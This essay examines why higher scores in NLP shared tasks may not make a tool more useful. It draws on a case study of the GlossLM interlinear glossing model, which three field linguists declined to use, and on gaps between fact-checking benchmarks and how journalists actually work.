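# Why better scores on shared tasks may not make a language tool more useful to its users

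## Shared tasks, metrics and what it means for a tool to be useful

A *shared task* is a research competition in which the organisers score every team's system on the same data with the same metric. Shared tasks are common in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, for example by translating it, summarising it, searching it or labelling its grammar. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, counted 67 of them at three major conferences in 2020. The winners gain recognition, and other researchers take up their methods. A top score alone does not show that a system would be the most help to its intended end users, who may be linguists, fact-checkers, clinicians or translators, but readers tend to assume it does, and the competitions seldom test this.

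### How a shared task works

Suppose a library wants to index the places mentioned in its digitised newspapers, and a research group turns this into a shared task. The organisers fix the input (one sentence at a time) and the output (the same sentence with every place name marked). Annotators mark the places by hand, and their answers are the *gold standard*. Teams get perhaps 10,000 annotated sentences to build their systems with, and the organisers withhold the answers to another 1,000 for the test. The organisers also choose a *metric*, a formula that compares a system's answers with the gold standard and produces a number, and a ranking rule, which usually just sorts the teams by that number. Teams run their systems on the test sentences and send back predictions. The organisers then compute the scores and publish the ranking.

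Shared tasks differ in whether they allow outside resources. In a "closed" track, teams may train only on the data the organisers supply, while in an "open" track they may add their own. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found closed tracks in decline, since most good systems now rely on ready-made components trained on other text.

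A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark, and it often accepts entries long after any competition has ended. Reiter, in *I dont like leaderboards* (2022), trusts these late entries less than the results of a well-run shared task. Authors who work alone may know the test data well, and if they try a thousand small variants, a few will score highly by luck. In a well-run shared task, participants don't see the test data before submitting and someone else does the scoring, but even a flawless competition shows only which system did best on that test.

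Shared tasks still have a good record. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, Liberman traces the method to a crisis of trust. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech researchers of building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything certain, and most American work on the general problem of speech recognition stopped. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at the US military research agency DARPA in 1986, he required all participating sites to share training material, test material and an automatic metric. The first aim was to reassure sceptics, but the arrangement also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, gave scattered groups a common goal, and provided sponsors with proof of gradual progress. Small improvements accumulated over the decades until speech recognition and machine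 translation worked well enough for many applications.

Fixed tests are also quick to repeat. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Common data also saves labour. According to *shared data and community evaluations*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, test collections for document retrieval held at most about 10,000 documents between the 1960s and the 1980s, and each group reinvented the process of building one.

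So metric gains can add up to tools that people use. But Liberman's evidence concerns gains accumulated over decades, so it is little help to a library choosing between this year's winner and last year's runner-up.

### What a single number leaves out

A metric has to simplify. If teams are to test every hour, a program must do the scoring, and if the organisers are to publish a ranking, each system needs one number. In the newspaper task there are naturally two. *Precision* is the share of the marked names that really are places; *recall* is the share of the real places that the system marked. As Church and Hestness note, it is convenient to reduce the pair to one figure of merit, and a common choice is the F-measure:

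F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The two are unlikely to be equally useful to the librarian, who can delete a false place name in a moment but has to reread the newspaper to find a missed one.

The gold standard also simplifies, because it often holds one right answer where several would do. Church and Hestness give the example of a picture for which "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat" and "hat" are all reasonable labels. The scoring program accepts only the one the annotator wrote down and counts the rest as errors, so in such cases the score understates how well the system did.

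The worry that such numbers are disconnected from any purpose is old. In *Machine Learning*, an editorial written on leaving the journal of that name, Carbonell (1992) observed that researchers in inductive learning (programs that learn categories from examples) reported percent accuracy on a standard public collection of data sets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". This was more an observation than a protest. Carbonell was contrasting inductive learning with analytical learning, where researchers were already placing the learning component inside a larger problem-solver and measuring whether the whole improved over time.

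Twenty years later Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, quoted that remark to criticize machine-learning research. Of 152 papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2011, 148 included experiments, but only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. Many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. Reviewers did not ask whether a given percentage improvement would matter to anyone. Wagstaff objected to the metrics because they use the same range for every problem, although the same score can mean different things. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more. The paper proposed measuring the money, lives, time or effort saved wherever possible. Its count of papers is evidence about what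 authors reported, which is weaker than evidence that their methods were useless.

NLP researchers admit to similar habits. In a 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 66% of respondents leaned towards tuning their systems to the competition's metric rather than to the real-world application, and 40% said they always did so. Several defended this in their comments, saying that people enter a shared task to do well in it and that some tasks have no obvious real-world application.

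### Intrinsic evaluation, task-level evaluation and usefulness

*That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) separates two ways of evaluating a language system, with credit to the information scientist Karen Sparck Jones. *Intrinsic evaluation* judges the system's output on its own, usually against a gold standard. Asking people to rate the output for fluency or accuracy is also intrinsic, because the raters don't use the text for anything. *Task-level evaluation*, which many papers call extrinsic, judges the system by how well a whole piece of real work gets done with it. For the place-name finder, that could mean having librarians index some newspapers with the system and some without it, then comparing the indexes and the hours each took.

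The user of a language component may also be another program. *Evaluation of NLP Systems* (Resnik and Lin, 2010) describes a grammatical analyser inside a search engine. The evaluator runs the search engine with and without the analyser, or swaps in a rival one, and scores only the search results. On this view, the analyser is an enabling technology whose value lies in its contribution to the larger application.

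Belz argued that by 2009 nearly all evaluation in the field had become intrinsic. Task-level studies cost more, and Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues suggest in *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems* that this is why so few appear. Organisers have sometimes acknowledged the limits of their results. Belz quotes the formal disclaimer on a 2005 machine-translation competition, whose results "should not be construed as indicating how well these systems would perform in applications".

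Task-level evaluation may still show only that one analyser gives better search results than another, not that anybody is better off with either. *Usefulness* here means how much better, faster or cheaper the user's work is with the system than with the user's best alternative, which may be working by hand, using an older program or asking a colleague.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, similarly define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system. They keep its measures separate (decision quality, retention, safety and so on) because a single total can hide harm to some users. The baseline is either what the person could do before using the system or what the same person could do unaided at the same moment. The second baseline suits a tool that assists with work in progress, provided that "unaided" still includes the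 person's existing tools. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 documented deployments, in fields from education to law, in which good benchmark results were not matched by real-world value. These cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that the problem is not limited to one kind of software.

The right baseline is often hard to obtain. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Sparck Jones describes an imaginary system for teaching house design to architecture students. The appropriate baseline seemed to be the performance of similar students without the system, but she supposes that this comparison is impractical and uses a notional "attainable speed" instead.

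Once usefulness is a comparison, a tool can be accurate and still useless. Let *s* be the time the librarian needs to mark one sentence from scratch, *c* the time to check a sentence the system has marked, *e* the share of sentences with an error and *r* the time to repair one. The system saves time only if

*c* + *e* × *r* < *s*

Suppose that marking a sentence by hand takes a librarian 6 seconds, checking the tool's output takes 5 and repairing an error takes 12. If 10% of sentences have errors, the librarian spends an average of 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.2 seconds per sentence with the tool, which is slower than working alone. Halving the errors reduces the average to 5.6 seconds, about 7% faster than working alone. As long as the librarian has to check every sentence, even a perfect system takes 5 seconds per sentence. If an older program already lets the library do the job in 4.5, no metric gain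 will make the new one worth adopting for speed. Something similar happened with a model for interlinear glossing (the line-by-line annotation of a text with word parts, labels and a translation). The model led its benchmark, but all three linguists who tried it said that glossing from scratch would be faster.

### From score to usefulness in four links

Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, found a hidden assumption in the DARPA speech evaluations, that "better subtask performance delivers better task performance". For a tool with a human user, it helps to break that assumption into four links:

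1. The scored task matches the user's task.
2. The metric weighs errors as the user does.
3. Better output leaves less work after checking and correcting.
4. The finished work is better or, where the gain is in time or money, at least no worse.

Each link can fail while the other three hold.

The library may need to know whether an article mentions Paris in France or Paris in Texas, when the competition only required systems to mark names. A system could then mark every name correctly and leave the harder work of identifying the places to the librarian. Belz points out that shared tasks generally leave the purpose of an application out of the task definition. The gold standard also fixes the form of the output in advance, so the competition cannot test whether another form would have served users better. Even when the task is right, the data can be wrong for the purpose. Church and Hestness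 call the distance between results in academic contests and results on sponsors' real problems "Godfrey's gap", after Jack Godfrey, who pointed it out to them. They attribute much of it to the assumption that test data resemble training data, but users bring texts that did not exist when the developers trained the system.

A shared task can set the right problem and still measure success at it badly. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between disagreement over what a task is and disagreement over how to measure success at it. In its survey of 46 practitioners, most of them academics, about eight common tasks, respondents rated machine translation as one of the better-defined tasks but thought poorly of its metrics. Speech recognition is a plainer example. Its standard metric, word error rate, counts every inserted, missing or substituted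 word. But a search index of recordings normally ignores word order and small words such as "the" and "of", so, as Sparck Jones observed, the metric penalises errors that cannot affect the search. According to Reiter, another problem is that almost all leaderboards rank systems on average performance, while many users also need a guarantee about the worst case.

**The remaining work.** Even if the metric matches the librarian's priorities exactly, a better score may not save time. Suppose a new system makes half as many errors as the old one, but the remaining errors are plausible, such as a person named Washington mistaken for a place. The librarian then has to read each sentence more carefully to catch them. If checking takes 5.5 seconds instead of 5, the total with errors in 5% of sentences is 6.1 seconds, and the saving is gone. This link matters only where somebody checks the output,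 so it doesn't apply when the output goes straight into another program.

Even if corrections take less time, the finished index may be no more useful. The library may spend the hours it saves on marking more places, yet its readers may find no more of the articles they want because they were already relying on full-text search. Sparck Jones described the same pattern in the search of recorded speech, where the retrieval method affects the results far more than further gains in transcription once the transcripts are fairly good. The index could also get worse, because a librarian who has come to trust the tool's marks may miss an error that nobody working from scratch would have made.

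## A glossing model that led its benchmark and that linguists would not use

Linguists who document endangered languages do a job much like the librarian's, except that they label every part of every word. Their usual format is *interlinear glossed text* (IGT), which sets out a sentence on several parallel lines. Rice, von der Wense and Palmer (2025), in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation*, illustrate it with a sentence of Arapaho, an Algonquian language that a few hundred people speak in Wyoming:

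| Line | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | nuhu' | tih'eeneti3i' | heneenei3oobei3i' |
| Segmentation | nuhu' | tih-'eeneti-3i' | heneenei3oobei-3i' |
| Gloss | this | when.PAST-speak-3PL | IC.tell.the.truth-3PL |

The last line gives a free translation: "When they speak, they tell the truth." (The 3 inside the Arapaho words is a letter.) The segmentation line divides each word into *morphemes*, the smallest parts with a meaning or a grammatical function, and the gloss line labels each morpheme. Lowercase labels translate the morpheme, while labels in capitals name its grammatical function, such as 3PL for third person plural, or "they". Full stops join the parts of a single morpheme's label. A reader who knows no Arapaho can see from the second word that *tih* means "when" and places the event in the past, that *'eeneti* means "speak" and that *3i'* means "they".

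Linguists use such texts to write grammars and dictionaries, and communities use them for teaching materials. In *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, Shimoji (2026) estimates that producing the texts takes about an hour of expert work for each minute of recorded speech. Many endangered languages have few fluent speakers left, and filling in labels leaves linguists less time to check their analysis with those speakers.

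### The 2023 shared task and its scores

SIGMORPHON, a group of researchers who use computers to study word structure, held the first shared task on glossing in 2023. *Findings of the SIGMORPHON 2023 Shared Task on Interlinear Glossing* (Ginn, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) reports that five teams competed on seven languages. The training data ranged from 261 words for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, to about 140,000 for Arapaho.

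In the closed track, a system received the plain transcription and usually a translation, and had to produce the gloss line without being told how many morphemes each word contained. The open track was easier because the organisers also supplied the segmentation line, both for training and for the test, and teams could use outside resources such as dictionaries. The winning system, Tü-CL, glossed 76.6% of words correctly in the open track and 71.3% in the closed one, averaged over the seven languages.

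The organisers used two metrics:

word accuracy = words with a completely correct gloss / all words

morpheme accuracy = morphemes with a correct gloss / all morphemes

Word accuracy decided the ranking. Morpheme accuracy gives credit for a partly correct word, but it needs a rule for when a system produces the wrong number of labels. The scoring program compares the labels position by position. If a word has too few labels, the program adds NULLs at the end, which count as wrong, and if it has too many, the extra labels are cut off the end.

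Suppose the gold gloss of a word is A-B-C-D and a system predicts A-C-D. The program then makes this comparison:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | A | B | C | D |
| Prediction | A | C | D | NULL |

Only the first position matches, so the morpheme accuracy is 1/4. But a linguist would only need to insert the missing B. *Edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, comes closer to measuring this correction work. Here the edit distance is 1, and dividing it by the four gold labels gives an error rate of 0.25.

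The cut-off rule can inflate a score. If the system predicts A-B-C-D-E, the program discards the E and scores the prediction 4/4, although the linguist still has to delete that label. Edit distance counts the extra label as one error too.

Neither method checks where the system divided the word. A system could split the Arapaho verb as *ti-h'eeneti-3i'*, attach the right three labels and get a perfect score under both. It could also get a perfect score without showing any division.

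### GlossLM and the three linguists

GlossLM went on to lead this benchmark. Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (*GlossLM*, 2024) built it to help documentation projects by automating the gloss line. They collected about 450,000 glossed examples from some 1,800 languages and trained one multilingual model on them. They then trained a separate copy further on each of the shared task's languages, a step known as *fine-tuning*. On unsegmented text, as in the closed track, the fine-tuned copies beat the earlier systems on five of the seven languages, while Tü-CL stayed ahead on Gitksan and Lezgi. On Arapaho, GlossLM's morpheme accuracy was 82.1%, against 77.8% for Tü-CL.

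These results depended heavily on whether the model's original training data included the language. Without fine-tuning, the model's morpheme accuracy averaged 2.4% across the four languages missing from that data, but was 79.8% on Arapaho, which made up about a fifth of it.

Rice and colleagues studied whether GlossLM would fit into a linguist's work. Two of the three researchers had helped to build the model. The researchers recruited three volunteers with more than ten years' experience of glossing: one in Arapaho, one in the Amazonian language Kotiria and one in the Zapotec of Teotitlán del Valle in Mexico. Each linguist supplied 25 sentences with English translations. The researchers ran the sentences through GlossLM and sent back the glosses for the linguists to correct using their usual conventions. The linguists then answered an eight-question survey and gave a 30-minute interview.

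All three linguists said in the survey that annotating the text from scratch would be faster and easier than annotating it with GlossLM.

| Language | Examples in GlossLM's training data | chrF++ on the linguist's sentences | Faster and easier, in the linguist's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arapaho | 36,957 | 79.45 | From scratch |
| Kotiria | 297 | 15.04 | From scratch |
| Zapotec | 28 | None | From scratch |

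The score, chrF++, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much short strings of characters in the output overlap with those in the gold standard. A nearly correct label therefore earns partial credit, though the linguist still has to correct it. Rice and colleagues could not score the Zapotec sentences because they had no gold glosses for them.

In the interviews, all three linguists objected that GlossLM produces only the gloss line, without segmenting the words. For the second word of the Arapaho sentence above, a user would see *tih'eeneti3i'* with "when.PAST-speak-3PL" underneath, and would have to work out which letters belonged to which label. Linguists normally move back and forth between segmentation and gloss as they analyse a word. With GlossLM they had to reconstruct the segmentation from the gloss, which Rice and colleagues think probably takes more mental effort than glossing from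 scratch. The Arapaho linguist gave the lack of segmentation as the main reason for not using the model.

The other two linguists also found labels that did not fit their languages. The Kotiria output contained glosses for person prefixes, which Kotiria does not have. In the Zapotec output, some verbs had a third-person label, although Zapotec expresses person with a noun phrase or a separate attached element. Rice and colleagues think the model was probably applying patterns from languages that were better represented in its training data.

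Linguists also complained that the labels did not follow their conventions. Even specialists in the same language may gloss it differently, so an unfamiliar label isn't always a mistake. The Kotiria linguist said that GlossLM "just invents lots of glosses" and could not tell what one of them, NARR, meant. Rice and colleagues searched the training data and found no NARR in any example marked as Kotiria, but 314 occurrences in examples whose language was unknown.

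The linguists also had no way to give the model rules. Many of the errors were regular, so a single rule that Kotiria verbs take no person prefixes could have removed a group of them. The Kotiria linguist suggested labelling a dozen of the most common grammatical morphemes by hand and using those labels to guide the output.

All three linguists mentioned Toolbox, an older program that suggests segmentations and glosses by looking words up in a database of the linguist's own earlier analyses. Toolbox cannot generalise to new words, but it saves repetitive work. The survey compared GlossLM only with annotation from scratch. If Toolbox is faster than that, GlossLM was further from being useful than the survey answers suggest.

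### How far the evidence goes

Only the Arapaho linguist's verdict conflicts with the score. The Kotiria output scored 15.04, so nobody who had seen that number would have expected it to save much work. Zapotec had no score, but with 28 training examples there was little reason to expect better. Neither language was in the benchmark, and Rice and colleagues describe no fine-tuning on either. Anyone who expected GlossLM to work well on Kotiria because of its rank was generalising from seven languages to an eighth, and could have found the mistake by scoring a few Kotiria sentences.

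The benchmark included Arapaho, the model was trained on tens of thousands of Arapaho examples, and it scored well on the Arapaho linguist's own sentences. The linguist still preferred to gloss from scratch. As in the library example, fewer errors save no time if checking takes too long. The missing segmentation made every sentence slower to check, because the linguist had to work out the divisions before judging the labels, and then still had to write the divisions down. If that takes longer than ordinary glossing, even an error-free gloss line would save no time.

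This account fits what the Arapaho linguist said, but nobody timed the work. After correcting 25 sentences in an unfamiliar format, the linguists estimated which method would be faster, and they might have sped up with practice. Rice and colleagues cite timed experiments from 2009 in which correcting a machine's suggestions was faster than labelling by hand.

The linguists also did not gloss a matching set of sentences by hand or try a second model for comparison. The study therefore tests whether one high-scoring system was good enough for them, but does not show whether they would have found a lower-scoring one even worse. A higher score might well help a linguist who had to work with a gloss-only model.

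The study shows that a linguist can reject a high-scoring model and gives a reason, but it cannot show how often this happens, because it had three participants and only one of them worked with high-scoring output. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and call for one that measures efficiency. The Arapaho linguist's reason is easy to verify without a larger sample, because anyone can see that the output lacks a line that linguists need.

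### Why GlossLM left out the segmentation

Rice and colleagues suspect that the omission goes back to the shared task. Its organisers, Ginn and colleagues, had divided the annotation of a language into four steps (transcribing speech, segmenting words, glossing the segments and translating the sentence) and chose to automate glossing. Teams received the segmentation as input in the open track and worked without it in the closed track, so none had to produce it. GlossLM's developers used the same test data and output format.

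Rice and colleagues call this a "very sensible engineering decision". The same output format let the developers compare GlossLM directly with earlier systems. However, they could have chosen differently. Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWoMP* that the shared task's files included segmentations, but the GlossLM developers did not train the model to produce them.

To use an open-track model, a linguist would have to segment a text before the model glosses it. Linguists seldom have a text that is fully segmented but still unglossed, because they usually do both steps together, one sentence at a time. The higher open-track scores therefore apply to a situation that rarely arises in practice.

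Another solution would be to run a separate segmentation program first and pass its output to the glossing model. Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues tried this in *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026). Their pipeline segmented words about as well as a model that did both jobs at once, but its glosses were far worse because segmentation mistakes caused further mistakes in glossing.

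They also tested the design behind Tü-CL, the winner of the 2023 competition, which divides words internally as a step toward glossing them. These divisions did not match the linguists' segmentations very well. A model can therefore gloss words well while dividing them badly, and the shared task's metrics would not reveal this.

Shimoji's broader objection is that the competition measured fully automatic production, even though its organisers wrote that automatic methods can never fully replace a documentary linguist. Shimoji thinks the better question is how to get the most out of the small amount of text a linguist can annotate carefully. Still, the shared task gave researchers common data for a problem few had worked on, and developers of later models, including some that do segment words, have used that data.

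### Models and tools built in response

Ginn and colleagues released PolyGloss in January 2026 in response to the user study. It produces the segmentation and the glosses together. In the version that worked best, each label is followed by its morpheme in brackets, so a linguist can see which part of the word the label describes. The Arapaho verb would appear as "when.PAST(tih)-speak('eeneti)-3PL(3i')".

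To measure whether the two lines fit together, Ginn and colleagues devised an *alignment score*. It replaces every morpheme and every label with an x, keeps the spaces and hyphens, and compares the two patterns by edit distance. Take the segmentation "the cat-s ru-n" with the gloss "DET cat-PL run.SG":

segmentation: x x-x x-x

gloss: x x-x x

The second pattern lacks two of the nine characters in the first, so the score is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. PolyGloss scored 1.000 on all nine test languages. Its output format all but guarantees this, because it attaches a morpheme to every label. The score compares the two predicted lines only with each other, so both can be wrong and still align perfectly. On Gitksan, PolyGloss had an alignment score of 1.000 and a glossing error rate of 0.597, or about six errors for every ten gold labels.

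On Arapaho, PolyGloss had a glossing error rate of 0.152, compared with 0.161 for GlossLM, or about one fewer wrong label in a hundred. PolyGloss also supplies a line that GlossLM lacked, and the Arapaho linguist had rejected GlossLM for lacking it. A leaderboard for glossing would show only the small drop in error rate.

Ginn and colleagues also looked for a way to predict where the model would fail. They used *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text. Across the nine languages, perplexity on held-out data accounted for about 95% of the variation in the glossing error rate (r² = 0.951). Annotation software could use this to withhold suggestions in languages where the predicted error rate is too high, which might have spared the Kotiria and Zapotec linguists some trouble. However, the correlation is based on only nine languages and concerns errors rather than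 time saved. Somebody would still have to find out what error rate linguists will accept.

The proposed remedy for unfamiliar labels is a light form of fine-tuning that a program could run overnight on a linguist's own glossed sentences. Ginn and colleagues tested it with up to 380 examples from Vamale, a language absent from PolyGloss's training data. The error rate fell quickly, and the longest training run took 12 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. This shows that the model can adapt to a new language, but they did not test whether it can learn the different conventions of two linguists who work on the same language.

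Alper and colleagues took another approach to alien labels with CWoMP, which appeared in March 2026. The model builds every analysis by choosing entries from a lexicon of morphemes paired with their glosses, so it cannot produce a label that is not in the lexicon. A linguist can add an entry without retraining the model. Alper and colleagues also found that 4.5% of the labels in GlossLM's Arapaho output were absent from the Arapaho training data, compared with 45% for Gitksan.

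But the restriction also causes some errors. In a Gitksan sentence about the arrival of the police, GlossLM correctly glossed the word "police" although that label was not in the Gitksan training data. It may have taken the word from the English translation, or recognised it as a loanword. CWoMP got it wrong because its lexicon had no entry for it. CWoMP can also miss spelling variants. In the data for Uspanteko, a Mayan language, it missed the morpheme for "grandmother" because the word is spelled *tiit'* in the training set and *tit'* in the test set.

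The ranking of the two models can depend on the metric. On Arapaho, CWoMP had a lower morpheme accuracy than GlossLM (80.6% against 82.1%) but a higher word accuracy (83.7% against 81.5%). On Gitksan, CWoMP was ahead on morphemes and behind on words. Alper and colleagues conclude that the metrics agree overall, and they do for most of the seven languages, but a specialist in Arapaho or Gitksan would choose a different model depending on the metric.

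*GlossAssist* (Shandilya, Buchholz and Palmer, June 2026) describes an annotation tool built around CWoMP. For each word, the linguist sees the proposed segments and glosses beside the matching lexicon entries, and can accept, edit or reject the proposals. Accepted pairs go into the lexicon, where the model can use them for the next sentence. Linguists can thus teach the system, but only one morpheme at a time. The lexicon would still have no place for a general rule such as "no person prefixes".

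Shandilya and colleagues expect corrections to become rarer as the lexicon grows. Their evidence is an experiment in which Alper and colleagues added the missing morphemes from the test answers to CWoMP's lexicon. On Lezgi, a language of the Caucasus, this cut the error rate from 0.19 to 0.14. Alper and colleagues describe such results as an upper bound, because a real user would have to notice that a morpheme was missing and enter it correctly. A tired user might also accept a plausible mistake, as Shandilya and colleagues recognise, and the mistake would then enter the lexicon.

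In July 2026, the field linguist Shimoji published a study of Irabu, a language of Japan's southern Ryukyu islands. The corpus was about an hour of speech, and a set of small models was trained on 47 minutes of it. Shimoji asked whether linguists should add another line to their annotation, giving the part of speech (POS) of every morpheme. The Irabu element *ga*, which has six possible grammatical glosses, shows why this might help. As a case particle between two nouns, it usually marks possession, like the English *'s*, but before a verb it marks the subject. A model given the parts of speech can distinguish these uses.

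When a human supplied the POS tags, the glossing model labelled 93.7% of grammatical morphemes correctly, compared with 89.3% without tags. When a program supplied them, the figure was 89.7%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The tagging program was right 88% of the time, but its mistakes did a great deal of damage:

| Automatic POS tag | Share of test positions | Gloss accuracy with the tag | Gloss accuracy without POS tags |
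|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.6% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong | 8.4% | 21.8% | 49.4% |

The tagger did slightly better on these grammatical morphemes than on the corpus as a whole. A wrong tag was much worse than none, because the glossing model was trained only on correct tags and had learned to rely on them. Correct tags added about 2.7 percentage points to overall accuracy and wrong ones subtracted 2.3, for a net gain of 0.4.

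Sparck Jones's hidden assumption, that a better component makes a better whole, therefore holds here only above a threshold. Shimoji estimates that a tagger has to be right about 88% of the time before it helps at all. One that reached 92% to 96% would add 1.6 to 3.2 points. A research group could raise its tagging score substantially but, if it stayed below the threshold, still leave the linguist with worse glosses than a model that used no tags.

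In Shimoji's approach, the program drafts every line, the linguist corrects the POS tags, and the program predicts the glosses again from the corrected tags. In the experiments, correct tags reduced gloss errors from 10.7% to 6.3%. The linguist has to check an extra line, but it uses only 32 tags, and Shimoji argues that someone who has just analysed a morpheme usually knows its part of speech.

Shimoji has built a browser tool for this way of working. In the fully automatic draft of the test sentences, 63.6% of words were right on every line, so a reviewer would have to edit roughly one word in three. Shimoji has not yet measured how long the review takes, so we don't know how much time the tool saves.

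None of these four projects has reported a trial of its system with documentary linguists other than the developers. Ginn and colleagues plan to work with the makers of existing annotation software, and Alper and colleagues leave support for real users to future work. Shandilya and colleagues are the closest to a direct test. They plan to use GlossAssist, which records the time of every acceptance, edit and rejection, to measure how efficiently linguists annotate in several languages.

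## When the scored task is not the user's task: automated fact-checking

Competitions in automated fact-checking have left out whole stages of the user's job, whereas the glossing competition left out one line of annotation that linguists needed. Researchers in automated fact-checking build software to judge whether public claims are true. Their best-known intended users are journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Full Fact, who publish articles explaining what is right or wrong in a claim.

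### A fact-checker's four steps and what the benchmarks score

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents. Their work followed the same four steps:

1. **Choosing a claim.** Fact-checkers monitor social media and take tips from the public. At one organisation, journalists bring candidates to a weekly meeting and discuss which ones are spreading and which they can check.
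2. **Finding evidence.** They look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the original video. They distrust news reports, which already contain somebody's interpretation. If no document answers the question, they ask an official or an academic.
3. **Judging.** The decision is usually collective. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears.
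4. **Writing it up.** The article links to the sources and tools, so that readers can repeat the check themselves.

Three well-known benchmarks cover parts of this work. FEVER, from 2018, consists of short claims that systems check against Wikipedia. AVeriTeC uses real claims that fact-checkers have already investigated, and systems search the web for evidence. CheckThat! is a recurring set of shared tasks on different steps of fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest edition.

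| Step | FEVER | AVeriTeC | CheckThat! 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Missing | Missing | Missing, though earlier editions scored it |
| Finding evidence | Altered: Wikipedia only | Web search | Altered: find the scientific paper that a post alludes to |
| Judging | Choose a label | Choose a label; no credit without adequate evidence | Altered: rank ready-made lines of reasoning about a numerical claim, then choose a label |
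| Writing it up | Missing | Missing | Altered: write the article from a given verdict and given evidence |

CheckThat! added article writing only in 2026. Systems receive the claim, the verdict and the documents the fact-checker consulted, so they start after most of the research is done. Even this reduced task is hard. In earlier tests by some of the organisers, language models wrote articles that fell well short of experts' work, mainly because the models failed to build an argument from the evidence.

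AVeriTeC comes closest to the middle of the job, because a correct verdict alone earns nothing:

AVeriTeC score = claims with a correct verdict and good enough evidence / all claims

Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report 21 submissions, of which the best scored 63%. But the score depends on how a program decides that evidence is good enough. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), the 2024 contest used METEOR, a metric that compares wording, and the 2025 contest replaced it with a method in which a language model compares the facts. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives both scores for the 2025 systems. These are the top five:

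| System | New score (decided the ranking) | Old score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.41 | 54 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.45 | 29 |
| yellow flash | 0.25 | 0.16 | 32 |
| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 0.46 | 19 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 0.49 | 7 |

Under the old score, EFC would have come first of these five and the actual winner fourth. The winners say the result surprised them. A newsroom cannot determine from the ranking alone which score better reflects the evidence its editors would accept, or whether better evidence is worth waiting almost eight times as long for. The fall from 63% to 33% does not mean that systems got worse, because the organisers had changed the metric and the test claims.

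### What researchers say the systems are for

The missing steps would matter less if researchers had a narrower use in mind and said what it was. For *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) coded the introductions of 100 highly cited papers. They found that 22% aimed to automate fact-checking fully, 18% aimed to help professional or citizen journalists check other people's claims, and 56% described at least one use too vaguely to assess. These categories overlap because a paper could describe several uses. The most common kind of vagueness, found in 31% of papers, was proposing to identify misinformation without saying what would happen next. A platform might delete the post, attach a warning or pass it to a journalist, and each would need a different tool.

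Some papers had clear aims but unsuitable methods. Of those that sought to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification (assigning a label such as "true" or "false"), and only 31% included any search for evidence. Finding and explaining evidence is most of a fact-checker's work. The figures are based on the papers' introductions, and a system with a vague introduction might still help somebody, but its developers have no user in mind whose needs they could test it against. Schlichtkrull and Vlachos later helped to organise AVeriTeC, which requires evidence for each verdict.

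In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) trained a program on the 2023 annotations and ran it on newer papers. They found more vague aims than before, but also fewer proposals for full automation and more work on drafting justifications to assist human fact-checkers. Papers that study language models out of scientific curiosity had also become more common, and these don't need to produce a useful tool as long as they are open about their purpose.

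### When no counter-evidence exists yet

A benchmark that includes a search for evidence can still make that search unrealistically easy. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that most datasets do this, because they are built on the assumption that a text contradicting each false claim exists.

The FEVER dataset contains the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. A system can refute it by finding on Wikipedia that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish. A claim that PolitiFact investigated, that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine, is harder to refute. If it were true, reliable sources would probably report it, but since it isn't, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production wouldn't kill that many sharks. A search might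 show that squalene, an oily substance used in some vaccines, comes from sharks, but that fact doesn't contradict the claim.

The fact-checkers got further by asking where the claim came from. They found that the claimant had assumed the COVID-19 vaccines used squalene. That assumption was wrong, which left the claim without support. Since they published their article, a search for the claim returns a refutation.

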